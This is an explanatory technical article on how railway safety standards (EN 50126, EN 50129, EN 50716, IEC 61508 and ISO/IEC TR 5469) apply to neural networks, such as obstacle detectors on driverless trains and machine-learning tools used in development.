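# How to assure a learned component inside a safety-related system, with railways as the main case

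## What does a railway safety approval require, and what is a learned component?

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. Examples include neural networks that transcribe speech or detect pedestrians in video. Assuring such a component means giving evidence-based reasons for relying on it inside a safety-related system, which is a system whose failure can contribute to death or injury.

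Railway engineers justify safety-related electronics through an established procedure based on a family of European standards, but learned components fit this procedure badly. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written from inside the train manufacturer Alstom, says that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it, and attributes this to the strictness of the standards.

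### The driver's lookout

Railways rank trains by grade of automation (GoA). *Goal-setting Principles*, from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, lists five grades, GoA0 to GoA4. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn*, an account of a German research project on driverless regional trains, describes each one. At GoA0 a driver runs the train on sight. At GoA1 the driver still drives but has some technical help, for instance with braking. At GoA2 the train runs itself between stops, while the driver starts it and works the doors. At GoA3 an attendant replaces the driver and can take over if necessary. At GoA4 the train has no operating staff on board, and Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, adds that this applies in emergencies too.

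Some metros have run unattended for decades. Their platform doors and secured tracks keep people away from the trains, so the designers could ignore unexpected obstacles. An ordinary railway line is open to trespassers, cattle and fallen trees. *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein* (Claij, 2026) reported in September that Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners had shown unattended (GoA4) running to be technically possible on regular track, but a safety approval requires much more than technical feasibility.

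In an unattended train on an open line, a machine has to watch the track ahead. In one design, a neural network classifies each image from a camera at the front of the train as "obstacle" or "no obstacle", and the train control system brakes if there is an obstacle. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4*, analysed a design of this sort for freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. In their view, engineers can specify, build and certify the train's reaction to an obstacle signal by conventional methods, but the detector is harder. Railways can't simply use a detector from the car industry, because a train has to detect obstacles at different distances than a car does and determine whether they are on its own track.

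### From a hazard to an approval

Safety engineers start from the hazard, the condition that could lead to an accident such as such a train striking a person on the track. For Gleirscher and colleagues, the hazard is a detector that signals "no obstacle" when there is one. The opposite error, a false alarm, stops the train unnecessarily. The railway duty holder, the body accountable for running the railway, then decides how often the hazard may occur. This figure is called the tolerable hazard rate in the 2018 edition of EN 50129, which the standards body NEN (2018) published in the Netherlands. The standard supplies no values, because national or international law sets the criteria for acceptable risk. A duty holder may estimate the risk to people directly, compare the system with an existing one, or argue qualitatively, as long as the result is a list of hazards with a rate for each.

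The supplier then works out which functions could cause the hazard and gives each one a tolerable failure rate. If obstacle detection is the only function protecting the person from the train, it receives the whole rate allowed for the hazard. Each function's rate determines its safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable the function must be.

| Grade | Tolerable failures per hour, per function | Average time between failures at the lenient end of the band |
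|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to just under 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to just under 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶ | about 114 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to just under 10⁻⁵ | about 11 years |
| Basic integrity | above 10⁻⁵ | under 11 years |

The times assume continuous running. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues (2026) give the same four SIL bands and describe SIL 4 as one failure in 100,000 years, which is right for the strict end of the band. Basic integrity is the grade below SIL 1, for functions with little or no safety role. Software inherits the SIL of the function it carries out.

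The supplier designs the system to that level and sets out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A railway safety case has six parts. The first defines the system exactly, down to version numbers. The second and third are reports on quality management and safety management. The fourth is a technical safety report with the design principles, calculations and test results. The fifth covers the safety cases of any other equipment the system depends on, and the sixth gives the conclusion. The conditions of use also apply to anyone who builds the system into a larger one. For example, if the supplier of a detector assumed a maximum speed, whoever builds that detector into a train must either respect the limit or pass it on in writing to the next user.

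An assessor then judges the evidence. For software at SIL 1 and above, *EN 50716* (2023), published by the European electrotechnical standards committee CENELEC, requires an assessor from outside the project team who is organisationally independent of everyone with a role in it. The standard allows the supplier to appoint the assessor, who may even work elsewhere in the supplier's company. Finally, a safety authority gives permission to operate.

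Three railway standards cover different parts of this work. EN 50126 covers the system as a whole. Its first part sets out a general process for managing reliability, availability, maintainability and safety. Its second part gives methods for deriving safety requirements and SILs and allocating them to subsystems, according to the catalogue entry for EVS's *EN 50126-2* (2017). EN 50129 covers safety-related electronic systems for signalling, including their hardware, and the evidence that they are safe. EN 50716 covers software, both in signalling and on board trains. It replaced EN 50128 and EN 50657, and the deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards passed on 30 October 2026.

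CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), the new edition published in May, describes the three railway standards together as the railway signalling equivalent of IEC 61508, the generic standard for the functional safety of electronic systems in any industry, so a supplier who has complied with them need not go through IEC 61508 as well. National bodies have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw standards that conflict with the new edition. None of these standards was written for a trained network that replaces a driver. Gleirscher and colleagues noted in 2023 that the railway standards of the time covered neither GoA3 and GoA4 nor functions whose behaviour depends on machine learning.

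### Two kinds of failure

A SIL asks for two different things, because equipment fails in two different ways.

Hardware breaks at random. Nobody can predict when a particular resistor will burn out, but records of thousands of similar parts give a failure rate that engineers can use in calculations. The 2018 edition of EN 50129 has an example with two identical units, each failing on average once in 10,000 hours, where both must fail together to cause danger. If the system detects the first fault and reaches a safe state within an hour, the combined rate is about 2 × (10⁻⁴)² × 1, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the fault goes undetected until a maintenance visit 1,000 hours later, the rate is only about ten times lower than with a single unit.

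A systematic failure comes from a human mistake in specification, design, manufacture, installation or maintenance. Duplicating the equipment does not protect against a mistake in the program, because both copies contain it and fail on the same input. All software faults are systematic, and CENELEC acknowledges in EN 50716 that there is no known way to prove that reasonably complex safety-related software is free of them.

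The standards therefore control systematic failures through working methods. Tables in EN 50716 rate techniques for design, coding, testing and other tasks at each integrity level, from mandatory and highly recommended down to Not Recommended (NR), which advises against the technique. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique must record why, unless they use an approved combination of other techniques instead. The lists for SIL 1 and SIL 2 are the same, as are those for SIL 3 and SIL 4. Once the supplier has followed the methods for its level, NEN's edition of EN 50129 allows it to leave systematic failures out of the calculation showing that it has met the target rate.

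A SIL 4 function has a calculated rate for random hardware failures and a documented history of careful software development, but nobody has shown by measurement that its software fails less than once in a hundred million hours. The standard states explicitly that the numerical target and the methods are separate conditions and that meeting one does not establish the other.

### Training and freezing a network

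The prescribed methods suit code that people write step by step from a specification, so that a reviewer can trace each line to a requirement, whereas a network's behaviour comes from training on data.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. At the start the parameters are more or less arbitrary and so are the answers. For an obstacle detector, developers collect images of track, and people label each one as showing an obstacle or not. They split the collection into three. A training algorithm runs through the first part again and again, compares the network's answer with the label each time, and shifts the parameters slightly in whatever direction would have reduced the error. Developers use the second part, the validation set, to compare versions and decide when to stop. The third part, the test set, they hold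 back to estimate how the finished network will do on images that played no role in making it. (In EN 50716 "validation" has another meaning altogether, namely confirming that a product meets the requirements of its intended use, and conversations between the two professions suffer for it.)

The developers then freeze the network. They fix its parameters and install them on the train as part of a numbered software release, and the network does not learn any further in service. Retraining changes the parameters and so produces a different component. Some systems keep learning in operation, but a frozen network at least gives an assessor a definite object to examine.

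The assessor cannot find a passage of code in the network that defines a person. The requirement reaches the product through the examples that somebody chose, which Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, call an indirect implementation of the specification. Gaps in the examples carry over to the product too. If the examples include hardly any people lying down, the network may never have learned to detect them, however well the programmers did their work. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) concludes that AI techniques differ so much from those in conventional safety standards that developers will need other kinds of safety argument.

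### Why systematic errors get a rate

The errors of a frozen network are systematic. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that software in a given state always returns the same output for the same input, and that this is equally true of components built from data. If the detector gets an image wrong once, it will get that same image wrong every time. "Non-deterministic output", which Myklebust and colleagues list among the typical challenges of AI, is therefore a misleading description of a frozen network, which repeats the same arithmetic each time. Its output varies because the scenes on the track vary. People appear in different clothes and postures, at different distances, against gravel, wet leaves or low sun, and a small difference in the image can change the output.

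*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) explains how fixed faults produce failures that look random. A program's faults permanently divide all the input sequences it could receive into a large set that it handles correctly and a small set that it does not. The surroundings determine which sequence comes next, so sequences from the small set arrive at unpredictable moments. The failures approach a Poisson process, with a constant average rate λ and a probability e^(−λt) of no failures in t hours, if four conditions hold: the outside influence is random; each fault comes into play rarely and independently of the others; the statistical properties of the surroundings stay the same; and the system restarts and continues after a failure.

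Their example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. One of its faults appeared only when the operator typed a particular, unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. The fault had been in the software from the beginning, but the overdoses would have seemed random to anyone in the clinic.

Successive camera frames of one person do not meet the independence condition, because they are nearly the same picture and a miss in one makes a miss in the next more likely. Counting frames as separate trials would make the detector look more reliable than it is. A better unit is the encounter, one occasion on which the function is needed, such as one person on the track ahead of one train. The chance that the function fails in an encounter is its probability of failure on demand. IEC 61508 uses failure rates for functions that work continuously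 and failure probabilities for those that work on demand, but the SIL table in EN 50129 gives only hourly rates. Multiplying the probability of failure on demand by the number of encounters per hour gives an hourly rate.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for with the SIL bands and find it falls far short. They may well be right, but accuracy is the share of test examples a model classifies correctly, while a SIL band is a range of failures per hour. Their comparison leaves out what is needed to relate the two, which is how often trains meet people and how many frames the detector gets in each encounter.

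By the same reasoning, a failure rate could be measured for ordinary software. IEC 61508 includes a statistical model for this in an annex, which Schäbe and Braband describe as controversial. Railway engineers have preferred to look for individual faults and rely on development methods. That approach is harder to sustain with a learned component. Kläs and colleagues argue for a probability target because some systematic faults very probably remain after training, and good techniques exist for estimating how often they will cause failures. A single missed pedestrian in a test is therefore unsurprising. As *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) observes of software in general, a counterexample proves that failure is possible but does not establish whether the failure rate is within the required bound.

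### The operational design domain

A measured rate applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. A stated set of such conditions is called the operational design domain (ODD). The German specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004, published in 2025 under the chairmanship of Fraunhofer IKS, defines it for railway AI as the operating conditions in which a system is specifically designed to function, including everything relevant in its surroundings. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite a small industrial case, a network that inspects photographs of welds. Its domain covers a range of brightness, rotation of up to 30 degrees either way, and a shift of the workpiece by up to five millimetres. An obstacle detector needs a much longer list, including the type of line, the train's speed, the weather, the light, and the tunnels, platforms and vegetation along the route.

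Railway safety cases already have something similar to an operational design domain (ODD). Under the 2018 edition of EN 50129, a safety case holds only within specified limits on external influences such as climate, vibration, altitude and electrical conditions. Beyond those limits, safety is not assured without special measures. These influences are things that might damage or disturb the equipment. For a camera and a trained network, the specification also has to cover what the scene looks like, which is harder to write down and changes with the seasons. If the developers collected their images between May and September and defined the ODD to match, the first snowfall takes the train outside the ODD, even if nothing on board detects the change.

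## How does assuring a delivered component differ from assuring a tool?

If a neural network fails in snow, the harm depends on where it runs. When it sorts recordings in an office for engineers testing a train, someone can notice and correct the mistake before the train enters service. On board, the mistake affects the train immediately. Railway engineers have less strict rules for software used only in the office, and the developer of a learned component may be tempted to apply them to one that will run on board.

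A support tool is software that people use to develop, test or maintain a product, and that does not perform the product's function in service. Examples include text editors, test programs and compilers (which turn source code into instructions for a processor). The rules for support tools are in clause 6.7 of EN 50716, CENELEC's railway software standard.

### The three tool classes

CENELEC ranks tools by what an error in them could do to the product.

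| Class | Worst effect of an error in the tool | Examples | Developer's duties at SIL 1 to SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | None on the executable software | Text editor; requirements tool that generates no code | Choose tools that suit the application and work together |
| T2 | Hides a fault in the product | Static analyser, which examines code without running it; tool that measures test coverage | As for T1, and also: justify the choice, naming the tool's possible failures and the measures against them; have a manual that defines its behaviour; use only justified versions |
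| T3 | Puts a fault into the product | Compiler for code or for data | As for T2, and also: have evidence that the output is correct or that errors in it come to light; assess any automatic code generator when choosing it |

Tools have fewer requirements at Basic integrity, where a T2 tool needs no more than a T1 tool, but a T3 tool still needs a manual and control of its versions.

T3 covers any tool whose output contributes, directly or indirectly, to the executable code, and CENELEC counts data as part of that code. This matters for machine learning, where nearly everything that determines the product's behaviour is data.

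Each new version of a T2 or T3 tool needs its own justification. The developer can reuse the evidence for the old version after showing that the changes do not cause problems with the other tools and that the new version is unlikely to contain significant unknown faults. This is routine for a compiler with published release notes but much harder for a cloud service whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months.

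### Evidence for a T3 tool

CENELEC accepts five kinds of evidence for a T3 tool, alone or in combination:

- **History of use.** The developer documents earlier projects, known anomalies and successive versions, and checks periodically that the tool still suits its purpose. The evidence can be qualitative.
- **Validation.** The developer runs the tool on test cases and records the functions covered, the results and any discrepancies.
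- **Diversity.** Two different tools do the same job and the developer compares their outputs. Alternatively, a second tool reconstructs the input from the output, or checks the output against rules. CENELEC's example is a program that checks the positions of balises, the transponders between the rails that pass data to trains.
- **Compliance with an integrity level.** The developer derives the level from a risk analysis of the process in which the tool is used, and shows that the tool meets it.
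- **Other ways of avoiding or handling the tool's errors**, such as verifying its output.

CENELEC also explains how a developer can justify using an untrusted compiler. The developer tests the compiled code thoroughly and uses checks or analysis to cover any parts that the tests cannot reach. The developer also checks for the types of error that a defective compiler would cause. If anyone recompiles the code after that, they repeat all the tests and checks.

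None of this shows that the compiler is good. A compiler could receive any of an unlimited number of programs, but only one of its outputs goes on the train, so how it would have compiled some other program does not matter. Engineers have that one output before delivery and can examine it for as long as they like.

A history of use, validation and compliance with an integrity level are reasons for trusting a tool, but they do not catch its individual errors. Testing, validation and assessment of the product can still catch those errors after the tool has done its work. According to CENELEC, the aim of the whole clause is for the developer to show that a tool's failure will not affect safety without some measure outside the tool detecting it. When a tool replaces manual work, the developer may check its output with the steps that would have checked the person's work.

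### When a tool becomes part of the system

If a tool is part of the system after deployment and contributes to its intended functions, CENELEC treats it as software, and the tool rules in Clause 6.7 do not apply.

Whether software counts as a tool or a delivered component depends on whether it contributes to the system's function. An obstacle detector on an unattended train is a delivered component because the train cannot keep the lookout a driver would without it. A diagnostic program is a tool because the train works as before when a technician disconnects it. Software used during operation can still be a tool, since CENELEC's examples of tools include diagnostic programs that monitor software in operation and a program that changes set-points while the system is running.

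For delivered software, the developer has to meet the rest of EN 50716 at the SIL of the function. This requires a complete and verifiable requirements specification, a design traceable to it, verification at each stage, tests, validation and, from SIL 1 upwards, an assessor. After any change, the developer has to return to an earlier phase. CENELEC's ratings of design techniques, including its rating of AI, also apply.

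A network developed earlier for another purpose also falls under the rules for pre-existing software. A developer who reuses one must document what it is meant to do, what it assumes about its surroundings and how it connects to the other software, and include it in the validation of the whole software. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the developer must also analyse how the network could fail and what each failure would do, and define a strategy for detecting failures and protecting the system from them.

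Following all of these rules would not be enough, because a learned model can execute its code correctly and still give the wrong result. *Intelligence artificielle* (2023), a position paper from EPSF, the French rail safety authority, concludes that the applicant also has to show that the training was done properly and found suitable parameter values. This conclusion seems hard to dispute, although EPSF admits that it has no expertise in machine learning and offers the paper as a contribution to debate.

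The five kinds of tool evidence do not transfer well to a delivered network:

- A good history in the office concerns other images, and colleagues were there to correct the mistakes. Schäbe and Braband's conditions for treating failures as random include surroundings whose statistical properties stay the same, and moving from an office archive to a train in service breaks that condition. A qualitative record cannot support a numerical failure rate anyway.
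- Validation on test cases is still necessary, but it has to support a claim about scenes that nobody has recorded yet. With a compiler, the developer could examine the one output that mattered.
- Diversity and output checks can move on board, as a second detector or a runtime monitor, which is a separate check that rejects suspect outputs in service. The checker is then itself part of the system and needs its own assurance. It also has very little time. A train at 120 km/h covers about 33 metres a second, so a check that took ten seconds would use up some 330 metres of track.
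- Compliance with an integrity level turns into the ordinary requirement for the function, with the level coming from the hazard on the track and no longer from the risks of the development process.

Designers must decide in advance whether a train brakes when two of its detectors disagree, whereas people can investigate a disagreement between two tools in an office after it happens.

### Three uses of AI

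The generic functional-safety world draws a similar line, with one extra category. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report usually cited as TR 5469, covers three uses of AI:

- **AI inside a safety function.** The network that looks for obstacles and triggers the brakes belongs here.
- **AI that controls equipment while a conventional safety function keeps the equipment safe.** For example, a learned controller could choose a train's speed to save energy, while a conventional protection system enforces the speed limit.
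- **AI used to design and develop a safety function.** A program that drafts test cases belongs here, and so does one that generates code.

The energy-saving controller is delivered with the train, so it is not a tool. The safety argument rests mainly on the protection system, but the controller can still affect safety indirectly. ISO/IEC gives an example of this effect, in which an AI technique can raise or lower the rate at which the system calls on its safety function. Suppose that the protection system fails on one demand in 10,000. If the controller needs it once a year, a dangerous failure occurs about once in 10,000 years. If the controller runs so close to the limit that it needs protection every day, a dangerous failure occurs about once in 27 years with the same protection system.

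ISO/IEC refines the three uses into usage levels. Level A covers AI in the safety-related system itself. In A1 the AI can make the function's decisions automatically, and in A2 it cannot, as with some diagnostics. Level B covers AI used only during development, and is split into B1 and B2 by whether the resulting function can make automated decisions. Level C covers indirect effects like the one above. Level D covers AI that cannot affect the safety function because the designers have sufficiently separated the two. ISO/IEC combines these levels with a ranking of AI technologies by how far existing standards can be applied to them.

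Under ISO/IEC, the developer still needs a suitable set of additional requirements for a development tool at level B, unless existing safety standards fully cover the technology. Levels A to C also allow training only during development, so a component that keeps learning in service would fit only at level D.

The successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is still in development and keeps the same scheme. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, which presents the guidance part of the series for comment, widens the development category to include AI that verifies safety functions. This is useful because verification tools cause some of the most awkward cases.

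### One network in two jobs

Suppose a supplier has a network that recognises people in images of railway track. At first, engineers use it in the office to search 100,000 short recordings from trains for ones that show a person, which they need to test an obstacle detector. The network picks out the likely recordings and people review its selection. Later, the supplier installs the same network, with the same parameters, at the front of a train, where its output triggers the brakes.

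In the office, the network is a T2 tool. If it overlooks a recording, the test collection lacks a case, and a fault in the detector may stay hidden. If the engineers used the selected recordings for training instead, the network would indirectly contribute to the detector's parameters, making it a T3 tool.

On board the train, the network is software with the SIL of the obstacle function. EPSF considers a model to be directly involved in safety whenever no person systematically reviews its output, including when a conventional algorithm uses that output to make the final decision. By this criterion, the network is directly involved in safety even if it only passes information to conventional train control software, already proved safe, which decides whether to brake.

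| | Sorting test recordings | Triggering the brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of overlooking a person | One test case is missing | The train does not brake |
| Who can catch the error | Reviewers, at any time before delivery | Other equipment on the train, within seconds |
| Specification | A manual stating what the network selects and its limits | Full requirements, including the ODD and the tolerable failure rate |
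| Evidence of performance | Checks on a sample of the rejected recordings | A probability of failure on demand that holds across the ODD |
| Evidence of development | Reasons for choosing this tool, with its possible failures and the measures against them | Training data, training process, and the conventional code that runs the network |
| Control of versions | A justification for each new version | A frozen release; retraining reopens the development process |

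If engineers use a network in the office to select recordings of people, and then test the same network on those recordings for its job on board, the test leaves out the people it failed to detect. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 recordings show a person, and the network selects 950 of them, makes no false selections and misses the other 50, mostly people lying down. In the test it will recognise the person in all 950 recordings, so its measured failure rate will be zero, even though it missed 5% of the original recordings that show a person.

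Checking a random sample of the rejected recordings would find few of the overlooked people. There are 50 of them in 99,050 rejected recordings, or about one in 2,000. Reviewers who checked 3,000 recordings would find one or two on average, and would have about a one in five chance of finding none. Test cases would be better drawn from a source that does not depend on the network, such as staged recordings in which the engineers know where they put the person.

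### Hard cases

A training framework, such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, is a software package that trains the model and produces its parameters. Because those parameters go on the train, the framework is a T3 tool, and its role looks much like a compiler's.

A framework resembles a compiler, but its output is harder to check. Compiled code has to do what the source code does, so an engineer can compare the two. A framework can do all its arithmetic correctly and still produce a network that overlooks people because the training images were poor. Evidence about the framework therefore covers only a small part of what could be wrong with the network's parameters. ISO/IEC similarly distinguishes the code that implements a model from the model's parameters. Existing safety methods can often cover the code, much as they cover a conventional software library, but the parameters of a neural network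 are often too complex for people to understand and verify.

Independent tests of the finished network will reveal many errors in the framework, because these make the network worse. An error that the training and the tests share is more dangerous. If the framework shrinks images one way in both training and testing, and the on-board software shrinks them another way, the network can pass every test and still perform badly in service. The supplier can guard against this by testing the network on the software and hardware that will run it on board.

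The inference engine, the part of the machine-learning software that applies the trained network to new images, also goes on the train, so it is delivered software. ISO/IEC notes that tools are difficult to certify when developers train with off-the-shelf packages like TensorFlow, but that TensorRT, which converts a trained model into an engine for use in service, is certified. A single machine-learning project can therefore include both tools and delivered software, and the supplier needs to list which parts are which.

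People normally mark the obstacles in training images, but another network, an automatic labeller, can do the job faster. Its labels shape the parameters of the delivered detector, so it is a T3 tool. If it also labels the test images, its errors can hide the detector's faults, as a T2 tool's errors can. Using it for both is worse than using it for either alone. For example, a labeller that does not recognise people lying down will train the detector to ignore them, and the test will then count the detector's misses as correct.

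Following CENELEC's provision about manual work, a supplier that would have had a second person check the first person's labels can instead have a person check the labelling tool's labels. The test labels should be checked more strictly, ideally by people who have not seen the tool's suggestions.

A developer can't collect many recordings of people in front of fast trains, so simulated scenes are an obvious substitute. CENELEC lists simulators among the tools for verification and validation, which normally makes them T2 tools. An error in the simulator, such as snow that looks unlike real snow, cannot change the detector but can let a bad detector pass its tests. If the developer also trains the detector on the simulated scenes, the simulator is a T3 tool.

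T2 seems too low a class for a simulator that supplies much of the safety evidence. The evidence that CENELEC requires for every T3 tool is optional for T2, depending on the developer's own justification. That makes sense for conventional software, where code review and other strong checks help compensate for a weak test tool. For a trained network, the safety argument depends far more on testing. A cautious assessor would want T3-level evidence for the simulator, above all a comparison of the detector's results on simulated scenes with its results on real recordings of the same situations.

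A language model can write source code for a signalling system, or the data that describe a particular station's track layout. Either output can end up in the product, so the model is a T3 tool, whatever the product's SIL. It is a tool rather than a delivered component because the railway runs the code, not the model.

Several kinds of tool evidence are weak for a language model. Each new version at least partly resets its history of use. CENELEC also requires a manual or specification that clearly defines the tool's behaviour, but nobody can specify a language model's behaviour nearly as precisely as a compiler's. However, the model's output is text that people can read, analyse and test before delivery, as they would a colleague's work. For layout data, a separate rule-checking program can do much of this checking, as in CENELEC's balise example.

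The checks have to be independent of the model. CENELEC separates the people who design, test and verify software, partly so that they are less likely to share a misconception. A supplier that uses one language model to write the code, the tests and the review loses much of that protection, even if a different person runs the model for each task.

*LLM-based Coverage Analysis of Tests and Requirements*, by Mariotti, Sarti and colleagues, describes a tool of this type developed at Alstom for railway signalling. A language model compares the wording of a requirement with that of a test and classifies whether the test covers the requirement, so that engineers can find mismatches early. If engineers still do their own coverage review, the model's mistakes have little effect. If the model replaces that review, its mistakes can leave a requirement untested, so the model needs the evidence required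 for a T2 tool.

A language model would become a delivered component rather than a tool if it generated data in service and the signalling system acted on that data without a check. For example, a model that turned a maintenance report into a temporary speed restriction and sent it straight to the trains would be contributing to the system's function.

Some learned models are used in service to advise a person, who makes the decision. EPSF's example is a system that examines rails for developing cracks and proposes maintenance, and AI inspection of trains in depots is similar. These models do not help to develop software, so clause 6.7 does not fit them well, and EPSF puts them in a separate category.

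A person who checks a model's warnings protects mainly against false alarms, but missed defects are what matter for safety. EPSF points out that a person can question a warning that looks wrong, but has nothing to question when the model wrongly gives no warning. An inspector who receives a false report of a crack can go and look at the rail, but may never visit a stretch of track where the model has overlooked one. Unless the inspector also checks some of the rails where the model reported no crack, the model's missed cracks need nearly as much scrutiny as those of an automatic system.

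### The draft amendment of 2026

EN 50716 rates AI as a technique in Table A.3, which covers software architecture. Some readers thought the rating also applied to AI tools, which would mean it restricted a coding assistant in the same way as a network that triggers the brakes. In April 2026 the committee responsible for the standard circulated a draft amendment, EN 50716/prA1 (CENELEC, *Railway Applications*, 2026). It adds clarifications and guidance on AI tools, including generative AI, but no new technical requirements.

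iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a catalogue entry that reproduces much of the draft, gives the proposed changes. A new note in clause 6.7 says that tools in any of the three classes can incorporate AI. Another addition concerns tools that rely on changing models, data sets or external services, particularly cloud-based ones. Developers should consider recording the versions of these as well as of the tool itself, and keeping local copies in case the supplier withdraws the service. A further sentence states that Table A.3 is meant for functions that run in service and does not apply directly to support tools or to the production of source code or application data.

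That sentence lets a supplier use a language model to write code for a SIL 4 system without arguing about Table A.3, but the supplier must still meet all the duties for a T3 tool. The amendment does not relax any requirements for AI on the train, because the drafters consider standards for verifying AI in safety-critical uses still too immature to support less restrictive rules.

The table applies to a network even though the network's parameters are data produced by a tool. A supplier might argue that it doesn't, because the draft takes the production of application data out of the table's direct scope. But the same passage keeps the table in force for functions performed in service, however the parameters were produced, and the network performs such a function.

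The draft is less clear about the training framework. Its explanatory annex says that developers who use machine learning to implement a function with a SIL would need to apply the relevant requirements of EN 50716 to the software of both the model and the training algorithm. If this means the full development rules, no off-the-shelf framework is likely to comply. But the relevant requirements could equally be those of clause 6.7, under which a supplier may use an ordinary framework as a T3 tool and provide evidence about its output. The second reading is more practical and fits the definition of T3 better.

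CENELEC's enquiry, the stage at which national members comment and vote, closed on 26 June 2026, and the result does not appear to be public. The last dated step on record is the close of national voting in Serbia on 5 June, according to ISS's *Railway Applications* (2025). DIN's *Railway Applications* (2026) records a German project for the amendment that began on 16 April. iTeh Standards gives 25 April 2027 as the publication date.

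A change in procedure could shorten the remaining steps. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* describes a new default under which a draft goes straight to publication after a positive enquiry, with a formal vote only if the committee makes technical changes. CEN plans to introduce its reforms in two phases, starting in the last quarter of 2026. If the new default takes effect in time to apply to this amendment, the amendment should be more likely to avoid a formal vote because it contains no technical requirements. If it is published in April 2027, the dates proposed in the draft would give national bodies a year to adopt it and three years, until April 2030, to withdraw conflicting standards.

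## What do the standards say about AI in a safety function?

EN 50716 advises against AI in any function with a SIL but does not forbid it. A supplier who wants a neural network to trigger a train's brakes has to record the reasons and convince an assessor. No railway standard yet lists the evidence that would be enough. Other industries have started to write such lists, but most are still drafts.

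### The rating in Table A.3

Table A.3 rates 19 techniques for software architecture. Number 13, "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", has a dash at Basic integrity and NR (not recommended) at all four SILs. CENELEC defines the dash as no recommendation for or against the technique. A supplier can therefore use a neural network at Basic integrity without justifying the choice, though the other rules for that grade still apply.

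Three other techniques in the table have NR at every SIL. One is backward recovery, in which software detects a fault and returns to an earlier state known to be consistent. None of the symbols means "forbidden", but a supplier who uses an NR technique must explain why in the software quality assurance plan, which records the choice of methods, or in a document the plan refers to.

CENELEC does not specify what the rationale should contain. For an obstacle detector, a useful rationale would explain why programmers cannot write adequate rules for recognising people, how dependable the network has to be, and what the supplier did where the usual methods do not work on a network. Good trial results would cover only part of this rationale.

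The table includes approved combinations of techniques, none of which includes AI. One combination for SIL 3 and SIL 4 consists of defensive programming (checks for abnormal values while the program runs), diverse programming (separately written versions whose results are compared), fully defined interfaces and a structured methodology, plus one more technique from a short list. If the supplier uses an approved combination, the assessor has to accept the choice and checks only that the supplier applied the techniques correctly. If the supplier justifies a different set, the assessor "may find this acceptable" but does not have to, even if the rationale is careful.

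A supplier could use an approved combination of techniques for the software as a whole and also add a network. CENELEC does not discuss this case. The natural reading is that the network still needs its own rationale, and that the assessor, who must accept the combination, does not have to accept a technique outside it.

### Obstacles besides the rating

A supplier who justifies using a network despite its NR rating must still meet the other requirements, and traceability, which is mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4, may be harder to satisfy. A supplier may replace a highly recommended technique if it records a reason, but CENELEC makes no such provision for mandatory ones. CENELEC also acknowledges in its guidance on machine learning that developers do not break system requirements down in a way that they can trace to the software's architecture and components. On a strict reading, the traceability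 requirement therefore excludes networks from SIL 3 and SIL 4, even though the NR rating does not.

A more lenient reading is possible, because CENELEC defines traceability as the degree to which someone can establish a relationship between products of the development process, and a collection of images is such a product. A supplier could link a requirement, such as detecting people who are lying down, to the training images that show them, then to the release trained on those images and its test results.

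ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives some support for this. It acknowledges that "detect all pedestrians" is hard to specify because nobody can list every case in advance, such as a person in a wheelchair. But it also refers to standards for industrial sensors that divide person detection into smaller functions. One such function might require a certain number of pixels or measurements to return a value within a stated tolerance. The lenient reading seems defensible, but a supplier would be wise to agree it with the assessor before collecting the images.

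Under clause 4.9, the supplier must also show that any technique it uses that is missing from the tables is effective and suitable for its purpose. The tables were written for conventional software, so much of the evidence about a trained network will come from unlisted techniques, each of which will need its own justification.

### The guidance in Annex C.3

Annex C.3.2, which offers guidance and is not binding, explains how machine learning relates to the rest of EN 50716. CENELEC treats the model's code, the training algorithm and the platform software that runs the trained model in the conventional way. For a function with a SIL, the relevant requirements of the standard apply to the code and the algorithm, and probably to the platform. The trained behaviour also needs an integrity that matches the function. CENELEC says that developers will have to supplement and enhance the existing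 techniques to achieve this, but does not say how. A supplier could therefore follow the SIL 4 rules to write, review and test the code that multiplies a network's parameters, but find no corresponding rules for the parameters.

The next part of the annex lists four unsolved challenges, which concern training data, verification, validation and misleading inputs. CENELEC wrote in 2023 that generally recognised good practice had yet to emerge, and that developers would have to overcome these challenges before AI could become a viable technique under the standard. The NR rating therefore reflects the state of knowledge in 2023.

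### The narrower entry in IEC 61508

The generic functional-safety standard has an AI entry too, in Table A.2 of IEC 61508-3:2010.

| Standard and entry | Basic integrity | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 50716: artificial intelligence and machine learning | No recommendation | NR | NR | NR | NR |
| IEC 61508-3:2010: artificial intelligence – fault correction | Grade not used | No recommendation | NR | NR | NR |

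The title of the generic entry limits it to fault correction, though people often cite it as a rating of AI in general. Its description covers AI that forecasts faults, corrects them or supports maintenance, using rules that developers can derive from the specification and check against it. This sounds like the expert systems of the 1980s. A neural network that detects people on the track does not correct faults, so the entry does not literally cover it.

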